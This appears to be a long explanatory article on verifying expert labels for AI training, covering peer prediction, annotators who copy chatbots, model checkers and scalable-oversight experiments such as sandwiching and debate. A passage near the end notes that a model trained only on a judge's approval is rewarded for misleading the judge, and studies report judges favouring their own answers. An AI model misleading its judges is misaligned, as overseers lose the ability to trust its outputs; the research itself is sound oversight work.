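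The third assumption is that people who make no effort all see the same signal. Peer prediction looks much better without this assumption. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 annotators who each labelled 50 items, with five annotators per item. When the annotators made a moderate effort, the best peer rules motivated them as effectively as checking more than 60% of the items would. But the simulated annotators answered at random when they made no effort, so they had no shared shortcut to exploit. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism may still be very strong in practice, because it is much easier to judge whether a chatbot's answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

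Annotators comparing model answers can rely on many shortcuts, including length, formatting and a confident tone. Flat pay with a bonus on randomly checked items therefore seems safer for expert work. The trusted evaluations used for these checks may contain random errors, but they must not be biased by the same shortcuts. Teaching assistants supplied the trusted evaluations in Gao and colleagues' example. A developer would have to use machine checks or carefully adjudicated items, and can concentrate its money on a small number of these.

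Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It favours answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of physicians choose a treatment but the group expected only 15% to, those who chose it score well despite being in the minority. This could help experts who know that a new guideline exists and that most of their colleagues haven't read it. Prelec's version guarantees that honesty is a stable choice only with an infinite number of people. Later versions work with small groups, but Gao and colleagues show that many of them are also vulnerable to signals that take little effort to observe, such as the length of an answer, because people who all pick the longer answer can predict one another very well.

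Another proposal, by Kong and Schoenebeck, uses the low-effort signal to test for effort. It pays careful experts for predicting what careless ones will say, on the theory that someone who has understood a proof can see how it would look to someone who skimmed it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people's knowledge has this kind of hierarchy.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

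Annotators can also save effort by consulting a chatbot, which is a much better guide than length and can write the explanation that goes with the grade. An expert who copies its verdicts will probably pass golden questions chosen for their near-certain answers, and will agree closely with colleagues who do the same. The developer then pays expert rates for judgements it could have got from the chatbot for almost nothing.

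The available figures on annotators' use of language models cover general online workers, not specialists comparing answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to summarise texts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. That self-reported figure probably misses some users and may include people who only tidied up their grammar. Specialists have more to lose if a developer catches them, but their tasks are longer and the time saved is worth more.

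Programs that detect AI-written text look for statistical patterns in the writing, so they don't help when the annotator only clicks on the better answer. Companies can also watch the annotator's screen. Mercor held screenshots of workers' computers, according to bianet. But a screenshot won't show a chatbot on the annotator's phone.

Zhang and colleagues adapted peer prediction to detect annotators who copy a chatbot, using only the answers. The developer asks a chatbot to label the items, then measures how often two annotators' answers match on the same item and subtracts how often they match on different items that the chatbot labelled the same. Annotators who only copy the chatbot match equally often in both cases, so they score about zero.

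Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and careful experts are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful experts agree on 82% of shared items. When the chatbot says A, each expert says A 74% of the time, so if they judge different items that got the same chatbot answer, their answers match about 62% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.20, which reflects what they know beyond the chatbot. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, their score falls to 0.06, although they are working just as carefully. The method therefore works worst in fields where chatbots are very accurate.

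Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, then simulated cheating. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the most reliable on groups that mixed honest and dishonest workers. It handles people who copy some answers and do the rest honestly. It may fail against someone who reads the item first and then decides whether to use the chatbot's answer, and Zhang and colleagues think catching such people could take many checks against the truth. It also works less well if annotators use a different chatbot from the developer's.

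Researchers using any of these methods will sometimes accuse honest people. In the example with the 80% chatbot, a score based on 100 items varies by chance by about 0.12 either way, so an honest expert and a copier could both easily score 0.08.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how many experts cheat. Suppose a test catches 80% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest experts. If 200 of 1,000 experts copy, the test flags 160 copiers and 40 honest experts, so one accusation in five is false. If only 50 copy, it flags 40 copiers and about 48 honest experts, so most accusations are false.

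A falsely accused expert loses her income and perhaps her reputation, and the developer loses a good annotator in a field that may have few. Other honest experts may leave if they see it happen. Experts who often agree with the chatbot because both are right are the most likely to be falsely accused, and they may start disagreeing with it just to look independent.

A developer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate and keep paying the expert in the meantime. An unannounced call about one of her recent verdicts could serve as a second check. If the call had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, requiring both would flag 128 of the 200 copiers and two of the 800 honest people. The developer could also let experts declare when they used a chatbot without docking their pay, since an expert who loses money by admitting it will say nothing.

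## Using AI models to check expert labels

A developer that forbids its experts from consulting a chatbot may still use one to check their finished work. A model can check a proof for a few cents or less, while a second specialist may need 45 minutes. Developers can use models as checkers in three ways, each giving the model more influence over the expert than the last.

In the lightest use, a model flags an expert's finished label if it looks wrong, and a person decides what to do, as when CriticGPT rechecked answers rated "flawless" or when models flagged suspicious answers for HLE-Verified. In the second, the model points out possible problems while the expert is still working, as in the Open Proof Corpus, where judges saw summaries of possible flaws. She may then correct a slip or adopt the model's mistake. In the third, the model replaces the second reviewer, so no other specialist reads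 her work, and she may soon learn to write what the model will approve.

### Scale AI's debate checker

Scale has tried the first two uses on questions at doctoral level, with models from 2025. Its human pipeline already used blind double solving, followed by a final check by another person. The company then added an automatic checker, which it calls "Solve-then-Debate":

1. Two models solve the problem independently.
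2. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they debate the difference.
3. A third model rules on whether the expert's answer and reasoning are correct.

On Scale's most advanced dataset, the checker caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model with the largest reasoning budget available. The rate at which it wrongly flagged correct answers also rose, by an average of 29 percentage points, but Scale doesn't state the starting rate. The dataset appears to be a private set of more than 500 problems, on which Scale used open-weight models and a judge much smaller than either debater. Other researchers have run similar debates with human judges who know less than the debaters.

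These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the test differed from real work in two ways. Scale balanced its test sets so that half the answers were wrong, far more than a competent team of experts would submit. For the two public sets, models wrote the wrong answers, and a checker may find those easier or harder to catch than a physician's mistakes. The private set contained contributors' real errors, but Scale relied on its final human reviewers to identify them, so any error the checker found that those reviewers had missed would count as a false alarm.

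Scale also ran the checker on real projects, just before the final human review. The share of items that the final reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. This is close to the 1.6% that would remain if the checker caught 82% of the errors, as it did in the test. But the drop in flags may overstate the drop in errors, because reviewers who know that a checker has already passed an item may read it less closely.

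In a live trial, Scale showed experts the possible errors the checker had flagged and its suggestions while they worked, without giving them the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the advice. Of those, 87% changed a wrong answer to the right one, or about 13% of everyone in the trial.

The 87% figure is weak evidence of how the advice would affect everyone else, because the experts chose whether to engage with it, and those who already suspected a mistake had the most reason to do so. Scale also doesn't report how many experts changed a right answer to a wrong one. A better trial would show the advice to a random half of the experts and compare the accuracy of the two halves, including those who ignored the advice.

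### How many flags are real

Suppose experts submit 1,000 labels and 90 are wrong, matching the 9% that Scale's final reviewers used to flag. Assume that a single model wrongly flags 6% of the correct labels and the debate checker wrongly flags 35%.

| Checker | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Total flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 21 | 55 | 76 | 28% |
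| Debate checker | 74 | 319 | 393 | 19% |

Only about one in five of the debate checker's flags is correct. In a balanced test with 500 wrong answers, it would raise 410 correct flags and 175 false ones, so seven in ten would be correct. If the experts were better and only 20 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, only about one in 22 flags would be correct.

Under these assumptions, the debate checker finds 53 more errors than the single model and raises 264 more false alarms, or about five for each extra error. It may still be worth using. At 45 minutes per label, an expert who checks the flagged labels finds an error every four hours, compared with about every eight hours if she rechecks labels at random. The 607 unflagged labels contain about 16 errors, a much lower rate than before.

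Whether these checks improve the labels depends on how the expert handles false flags. If she corrects all 74 real errors but wrongly accepts 23% of the false flags, she introduces as many errors as she fixes. A developer that automatically changed every flagged label would end up with far more errors than it started with.

### Counting a model's votes

A developer can reduce false alarms by asking a model for several verdicts and acting on how many agree. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* tested this on answers to university-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each answer eight times against a correct solution. Mathematicians then graded 600 of the answers without knowing the model's verdicts.

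| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Accepted by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The study's rule rejected an answer if at least one review reported an error. Mathematicians disagreed with 8.7% of the rule's acceptances and 18.1% of its rejections. Overall, the model matched their final verdicts 85.9% of the time, not far below the 89.4% agreement between two mathematicians. When only one review reported an error, it was usually wrong, since the mathematicians accepted 68.4% of those answers.

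Based on these figures, the developer could reasonably accept the answers that passed all eight reviews, reject those that failed all eight, and send only the remaining 26% to mathematicians. If those mathematicians reached the same verdicts as the study's mathematicians, about 5% of the final labels would be wrong by the study's standard, compared with 14% if all the labels came from the model.

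Eight reviews by one model are far from independent, however. About 7% of the answers that mathematicians rejected had passed all eight reviews. If the reviews were independent, each would have to miss about 72% of flawed answers to produce that result, and the chance of all eight flagging a given flawed answer would be less than 1 in 20,000. In fact, about 59% of the flawed answers were flagged by all eight. The model evidently finds some errors every time and misses others every time, so repeating the review does little to catch the errors it misses.

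*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three cheap models from different companies to grade 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems, with a correct solution in view. Human graders had passed 85.5% of the attempts that all three models passed, so about one in seven of the unanimous passes was wrong by the human standard.

This is lower than the 91.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna mostly because of another base-rate effect. The human graders passed only about 34% of the olympiad attempts, while the mathematicians accepted about 48% of the textbook answers. In both studies, unanimous votes passed about 7% of the flawed work. That share is a better measure for comparing checkers than the share of passes that are correct, which also depends on how much of the work was correct to begin with.

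Requiring unanimity also rejected more good proofs. It passed 77.7% of the proofs that humans had passed, compared with 91.2% for a majority vote. However, only 74.4% of the proofs a majority vote passed were correct. Grayzel recommends unanimity when wrong passes would have serious consequences, and notes that agreement with human grades doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

Running all three models costs less than a cent per proof. At the $111 an hour that Mercor claims to pay, 45 minutes of an expert's time costs about $83, so almost all the cost of such a checker comes from experts reviewing the proofs it flags.

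### Can a model grade a question it cannot answer?

Both proof studies gave the models a correct solution. A developer that hires experts because its own researchers can't solve the problem often doesn't have one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much having a correct solution matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models judged the same answers.

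In one test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from two. The table shows GPT-4o's (OpenAI) agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Solution given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's | 0.92 | 0.83 |

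Without an expert's solution, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving it its own solution made it worse, because it then marked answers against its own mistake. With an expert's solution, it judged answers to these questions nearly as well as answers to questions it could answer.

The expert's solution has to be right, though. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges altered solutions that reached a wrong answer. When the five judges graded single answers to questions that GPT-4o could answer, their agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 with no solution to 0.21 with a wrong one. A developer checking expert labels often has only the expert's own solution, which is what it needs to check. If that solution contains an error, a model that uses it as a reference will tend to confirm the error.

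GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models can answer many more of these questions. But better models still have the same problem with harder questions, which are the ones developers now pay experts to judge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers the explanation that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the question again, at least implicitly, and compare the result. This explanation applies to questions with a single answer and no rubric or outside evidence.

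Newer experiments mostly support the link between solving and judging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model compared two answers to the same query, one of which a smaller model had written with the help of a user's feedback. The larger model preferred that answer 87.7% of the time on queries where it could improve its own answer without the feedback, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed the feedback to do so.

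*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a strong but incomplete link between how well models solve math problems and how well they assess solutions. Models sometimes failed a problem but correctly recognised that someone else's solution was sound, and sometimes solved a problem but couldn't find the first wrong step in another solution. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) likewise found that the models best at solving engineering problems were not always the most reliable at judging students' work.

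A developer could therefore test a checker model on items that two experts have already solved separately. The developer would have the model answer each item before seeing any label, then compare its flags on the items it got right with its flags on those it got wrong. If the flags are reliable only when the model's own answer is right, it can't replace a second reviewer on items it gets wrong. A missing flag would also be weak evidence that a label is correct, because judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).

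### How a check becomes circular

A model is useful as a second reviewer only if its errors differ from the expert's. Models learn from the same textbooks and websites as experts, and sometimes from the experts' own labels. Suppose that 30 of the 90 wrong labels in the earlier example come from an outdated guideline that the model also learned. The checker catches 82% of the other 60 but none of these 30, so it finds 49 errors instead of 74. Of the 41 errors it misses, 30 come from the outdated guideline, and a model trained on those labels will learn that guideline too.

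Such errors can also make AI help look better than it is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI model. The X-rays came from the same public collection whose labels the model had learned from. If the model and the collection's label shared an error, a student who accepted the error would be marked correct, and a student who noticed it would be marked wrong.

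The students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. The team then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images independently. These three readers judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. This doesn't prove that the first gain was false, since 27 images give a weaker test and the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images. But if a developer tests a checking model against the same kind of labels it was trained on, the developer can't tell whether the model is making people more accurate or just more likely to agree with it.

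The expert may also defer to the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that a model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers, but left open whether specialists would resist them better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimates in view.

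The experts did better with the AI overall. But after bad advice, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in other areas of medicine. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people change their estimates after two weeks anyway. Still, in their final estimates the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first figure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure made everyone rely on it more and made the resulting errors larger.

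Labels can also carry an error from one model to the next when the developer trains a new model on the checked labels and then uses it to check the next batch. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judge models trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in those evaluations. A new checker that has learned the outdated guideline will agree with the experts more often and so raise fewer flags. This will look to the developer like better labels, and the number of flags at final review could fall just as it did at Scale.

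### Keeping the check independent

The simplest protection is to have the expert judge each item before seeing the model's advice. In Baltay and colleagues' experiment, students recorded what they saw, a diagnosis and their confidence before the model's verdict appeared. A developer that saves the expert's verdicts from before and after the advice always has one that the model didn't influence. On items with known answers, it can also count how often she changes a wrong verdict to a right one and how often she does the reverse.

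An expert who judges first can still defer to the AI afterwards, so the developer should also make it as easy to reject the AI's advice as to accept it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Using a model from a different family, meaning one from another developer or line of models, also helps, but less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, measured how strongly the judges' errors went together. The correlation was 0.53 for two models of the same family and 0.34 for models of different families. The study converts such figures into a number of independent votes:

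independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Two judges from one family are therefore worth 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families 1.5. At a correlation of 0.34, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than three. Other studies found similar limits. Nine judges from seven families amounted to about 2.2 votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and ten judges to about 3.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

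The checker should also come from a different family than the model whose answers the expert is grading. Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges were more likely to pass wrong answers they had written themselves, and that giving them an expert's solution reduced this bias. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that judges slightly preferred answers from their own family when the reference answers were fragmentary. Most expert judgements come with no reference answer at all, so the bias may be stronger there.

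None of these steps reveals an error that experts and models of every family share. To find such errors, people have to check a random sample of the labels that the model did not flag. In the example without shared errors, about 2.6% of the unflagged labels are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about five errors. If the model follows the same outdated guideline as the experts, 6.5% are wrong, and the sample should contain about 13. The difference will usually be visible, but only if the people checking don't follow that guideline too. Checking 200 labels would take 150 hours at 45 minutes per label. The developer should mix flagged and unflagged labels without saying which are which, so that the flags don't sway the people checking.

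## What scalable oversight research says about judging those who know more

A researcher reviewing a cardiologist's grades of a model's work can't follow all of the cardiologist's reasoning, and the cardiologist may be unable to follow all of the model's. Both are supervising someone or something that knows more than they do. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. Its experiments mostly concern people supervising models, as the cardiologist does, but many are also relevant to researchers supervising experts.

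### Sandwiching

Testing a method of supervision requires somebody who knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested choosing tasks on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and called this "sandwiching". The less able group tries to make the model perform as well as it would if the more able group supervised it. In one of her examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, then people who can't code try to match the result. In another, people who barely know French supervise translations between French and English.

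*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with its performance, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then judge the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because once models surpass everyone, no experts will be left to judge the result.

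The team then tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, or 100 questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
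| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone, but worse than the experts. They were also overconfident. 19% of the answers were wrong on the exam questions where the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence.

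Some of the participants' techniques would also work on a human expert. The participants asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, and asked whether each option was true or false instead of which was best. They also restarted the conversation between questions so that the model's earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A researcher can't do this with an expert, who will remember what she said and keep her later answers consistent with it. He could put each question to a different expert, but that costs more.

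Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of two groups of five because those two scored 84% and 89% without the model and so knew too much to count as non-experts. The researchers could see this only because they had existing answer keys, which supplied the correct answers in place of experts. A developer screening experts lacks that part of the sandwiching setup, because the experts are the people it needs to examine.

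A developer could still use sandwiching to test its own screening. Researchers who know no chemistry could rank 20 chemists using only the methods they plan to use on mathematicians. They would then compare the ranking with the chemists' scores on questions that had been carefully solved twice and whose answers they had not seen. Researchers still use sandwiching to test models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, people with little software expertise guide a model in writing product requirements, and an expert evaluates the result.

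### One adviser or two

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran it like this:

1. The judge receives a question with two possible answers, one of them right.
2. Each of two debaters receives one answer to defend.
3. In each round, both write an argument at the same time, having read the previous rounds.
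4. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. A researcher reading one expert's explanation of her own grade is in that position too.

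Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read but the judges could not. A program marked which of the advisers' quotations appeared in the story.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most likely to convince the judge. The model judges then became more accurate under debate but less accurate under consultancy. This is a good reason not to reward a lone expert for how convincing her explanations are.

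*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information but less ability, the gain was small or absent. These weaker results are probably the better guide to judging expert annotators, because a researcher can look up most of what a mathematician reads but still can't follow the proof.

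Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, a position closer to an expert annotator's. The judges were as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often. A researcher may therefore learn very little from an expert's unopposed explanation about whether she is right, even if she is honest.

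### Debates in front of people

Most participants in these experiments were models. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

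After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate was statistically significant, but the final 57.6% comes from only about 90 people and isn't clearly better than chance. A group that starts at 41% will also improve by switching answers at random. The evidence is stronger if one includes participants who read a debate before a group discussion. Of these roughly 220 people, 61.3% chose correctly after reading, which is hard to attribute to chance.

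Combining several people's independent votes brought accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Researchers who read two experts' arguments should therefore vote separately. Their combined vote still can't replace a third expert, because a panel like this is right only about two times in three.

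*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports higher accuracy for debates about COVID-19, with 70.1% for people and 78.5% for models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not dependably help model judges. Among models not told to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer that wants a model to settle experts' disputes should first check whether arguments make that model more or less accurate on questions with known answers.

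### Could two experts argue in front of a researcher?

Human experts disagree because each believes her own answer, not because she was assigned it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such disputes in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, with models as both the experts and the judges. Two strong models answered difficult questions separately, and the team kept 620 questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. A weaker model then judged each dispute.

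In one version, each model defended its original answer. In another, each wrote its arguments without seeing the other's. In the third, which the team calls disagreement resolution, the models worked together to find the premise or step on which they differed, and could change their answers.

| What the judge relied on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
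| Two separate sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always siding with the stronger model | 64.6% |

The last row shows the stronger model's own accuracy on these questions, without a judge, and it is higher than that of every method in the table. On average, the judges would have done better by ignoring the arguments and accepting the answers of the model with the better record.

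Disagreement resolution also left the judge little to decide. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all its errors were therefore cases in which one model had persuaded the other to abandon the right answer, which Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps". The same can happen when two human experts discuss a disagreement, so the developer needs to keep the answers they gave before the discussion.

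With human experts too, it is hard to do better than trusting the one with the better track record. Suppose one expert is right on 95% of two-option items and another on 85%, with independent errors. They disagree on 18.5% of items, and the better expert is right in 77% of those disagreements. A researcher who reads both arguments and picks the right side less than 77% of the time would do better to side with the more accurate expert every time. If the two experts are equally accurate, their records don't help, and even a modest ability to judge arguments is useful.

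Some experiments have tested human debaters directly, with mixed results. Kenton and colleagues recount early experiments on reading questions in which people debated for one or two turns without significantly improving the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues later found that debates between strong human debaters did help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' mistakes in their version of consultancy arose because the human consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But these debaters knew more than their judges because they had read a story, which is very different from two mathematicians disagreeing about a proof.

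The evidence best supports using an exchange between experts to find something the researcher can check. Each expert could name the line the dispute depends on and cite a source or a small calculation that would settle it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses such questioning with two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If the two together let a false claim through at most 40% of the time, four independent checks would all miss it at most 2.6% of the time. If the experts can't find anything to check, the researcher should send the item to a third expert instead of choosing the more convincing argument.

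### Making a few expert judgements go further

Debate and consultancy are for answers that people can't judge. Developers more often have answers that an expert can judge, but far too many of them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to train models on tasks with no simple check when only some answers can receive an expert assessment:

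1. The expert writes assessments of a sample of the model's answers.
2. A cheaper model learns from these assessments and becomes the grader.
3. The model in training practises against the grader's scores.
4. The expert assesses fresh answers, the grader learns from them, and training continues.

The fresh assessments are needed because a model trained too long against a weak grader produces answers that the grader rates highly but the expert doesn't.

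Ye and Benton tried this on short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and on plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Instead of human experts, they used Claude Opus 4.1 to assess the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 to assess the plans. They measured how much of the improvement from having these expert models grade everything remained when the models graded much less.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
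|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Written guidance in its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on the expert's assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining was clearly the best method. Written guidance helped the weaker grader a lot but did not help with the research plans. The result in the first row also required some expert assessments, which the team needed to tell when to stop training.

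The expert's written feedback was more useful than its scores for training a grader. A grader trained only on the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update. One trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both. If the same holds for human experts, a developer should pay physicians to explain their grades even when nobody on its staff can follow the explanations.

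Even with these savings, using human experts would be expensive. The cheapest retraining run on stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At 45 minutes each, the first 3,000 alone would take a human expert 2,250 hours and cost about $250,000 at the average rate Mercor claims.

But the experiment can't show whether the expert's judgments were worth copying. Opus both provided the assessments and scored the final results, so a grader that learned all of Opus's mistakes would count as a complete success. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for human experts. The method would also spread real specialists' errors further, because if one assessment replaces ten, any outdated guideline behind it has ten times the influence.

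### Where people differ from models

Human experts can be more independent of one another than copies of a model. Carro and colleagues gave panels of model judges either a true or a false belief about a topic, then let them discuss a debate. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion was therefore useful on the mixed panels, though it had been slightly harmful on the panels of copies. Specialists who trained at different schools should have some of the same advantage.

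Experts also have more to lose than a model does. If a developer trains a model only on its judge's approval, misleading the judge is rewarded as much as being right. A physician has a licence and a reputation to protect, which probably makes her more honest in a dispute than a model trained to win. Legal liability adds little to that incentive, because harm from a chatbot's answer is hard to trace to one annotator's grade.

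Khan, Kenton and Jiang and their colleagues all gave the judge a dispute in which one side was right. Real disputes can be harder because two human experts can both be wrong, and a researcher who has to pick a winner will then accept a wrong answer. He needs the option of rejecting both.

Society's long experience with experts isn't entirely reassuring either. A reader who commented on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, so she relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. The reader argued that although people have faced this problem for centuries, an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a better contract.

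### Scoring oversight against a faulty key

All of these experiments need an answer key, and expert-written keys are often wrong. Suppose a key to two-option questions has errors on 10% of them, and a method of oversight is right on 95%, with independent errors. Its score is only 86%, because a faulty key lowers an accurate method's score just as it lowers an accurate annotator's. If *e* is the key's error rate and *a* the method's true accuracy, the earlier formula for an annotator's agreement with a researcher becomes

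score = e + (1 − 2e) × a

| Method | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 60% | 58% |
| Good oversight, independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect oversight | 100% | 90% |
| Repeats all the key's errors and makes no others | 90% | 100% |

Independent errors shrink every difference between methods by a fifth, so researchers need more questions to detect a difference. If they know the key's error rate, they can correct for the shrinkage by solving the formula for *a*. The case in the last row is more serious because no such correction would help. If advisers share the false beliefs of the experts who wrote the key, a method that convinces judges of those beliefs will outscore one that shows they are false.

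Of the 620 disputes that Jiang and colleagues studied, 168 came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers. When the exam's answer key is wrong, two models that both reach the correct answer will appear to be in an agreement trap. This might partly explain why one pair of models scored only about 38% on that exam with disagreement resolution, although the other pair scored about 60%.

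Khan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, which made their answer key unusually reliable. But this means that the strongest evidence for debate doesn't cover the questions developers need help with, which are those on which informed people disagree.

### When the model knows more than the expert

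Sandwiching stops working when no human group is better than the model. The 2026 studies described earlier don't show how close each field is to that point. In physics, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failures on one exam came from faulty questions or answers. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with mathematicians almost as often as they agreed with one another, but it had a correct solution to work from. In programming, GPT-5.2 solved problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, but the answers may have been in its training data. In medicine, pathology experts made better estimates with a model's help, but that doesn't show that the model could work without them.

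An expert can remain useful after the model becomes more accurate than she is. Take the earlier example of two experts, and let the model be right on 95% of items and the expert on 85%. Replacing the model's answer with hers whenever they disagree would lower accuracy from 95% to 85%. But they disagree on only 18.5% of the items, and those items contain 85% of the model's errors. Where they agree, the answer is right 99% of the time. The developer should therefore use her disagreements to choose which items to check more closely, not to overrule the model. These checks will miss the mistakes they both make.

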